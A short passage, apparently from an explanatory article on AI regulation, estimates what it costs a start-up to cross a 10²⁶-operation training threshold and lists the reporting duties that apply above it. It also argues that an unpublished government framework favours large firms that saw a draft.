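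For now, most start-ups fall below the 10²⁶-operation threshold. Reaching it would take about 70 million chip-hours on H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $140 million, more than most start-ups can afford. The audit and verification duties begin only at much higher levels of spending, but a developer just above 10²⁶ would still have to publish information about its model and report serious incidents, and the Commerce Department could still restrict the model in an emergency.

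The informal system also favours large firms, perhaps more than a published one would, because some of them saw a draft of the government's framework, while smaller developers have to guess what the unpublished rules are.
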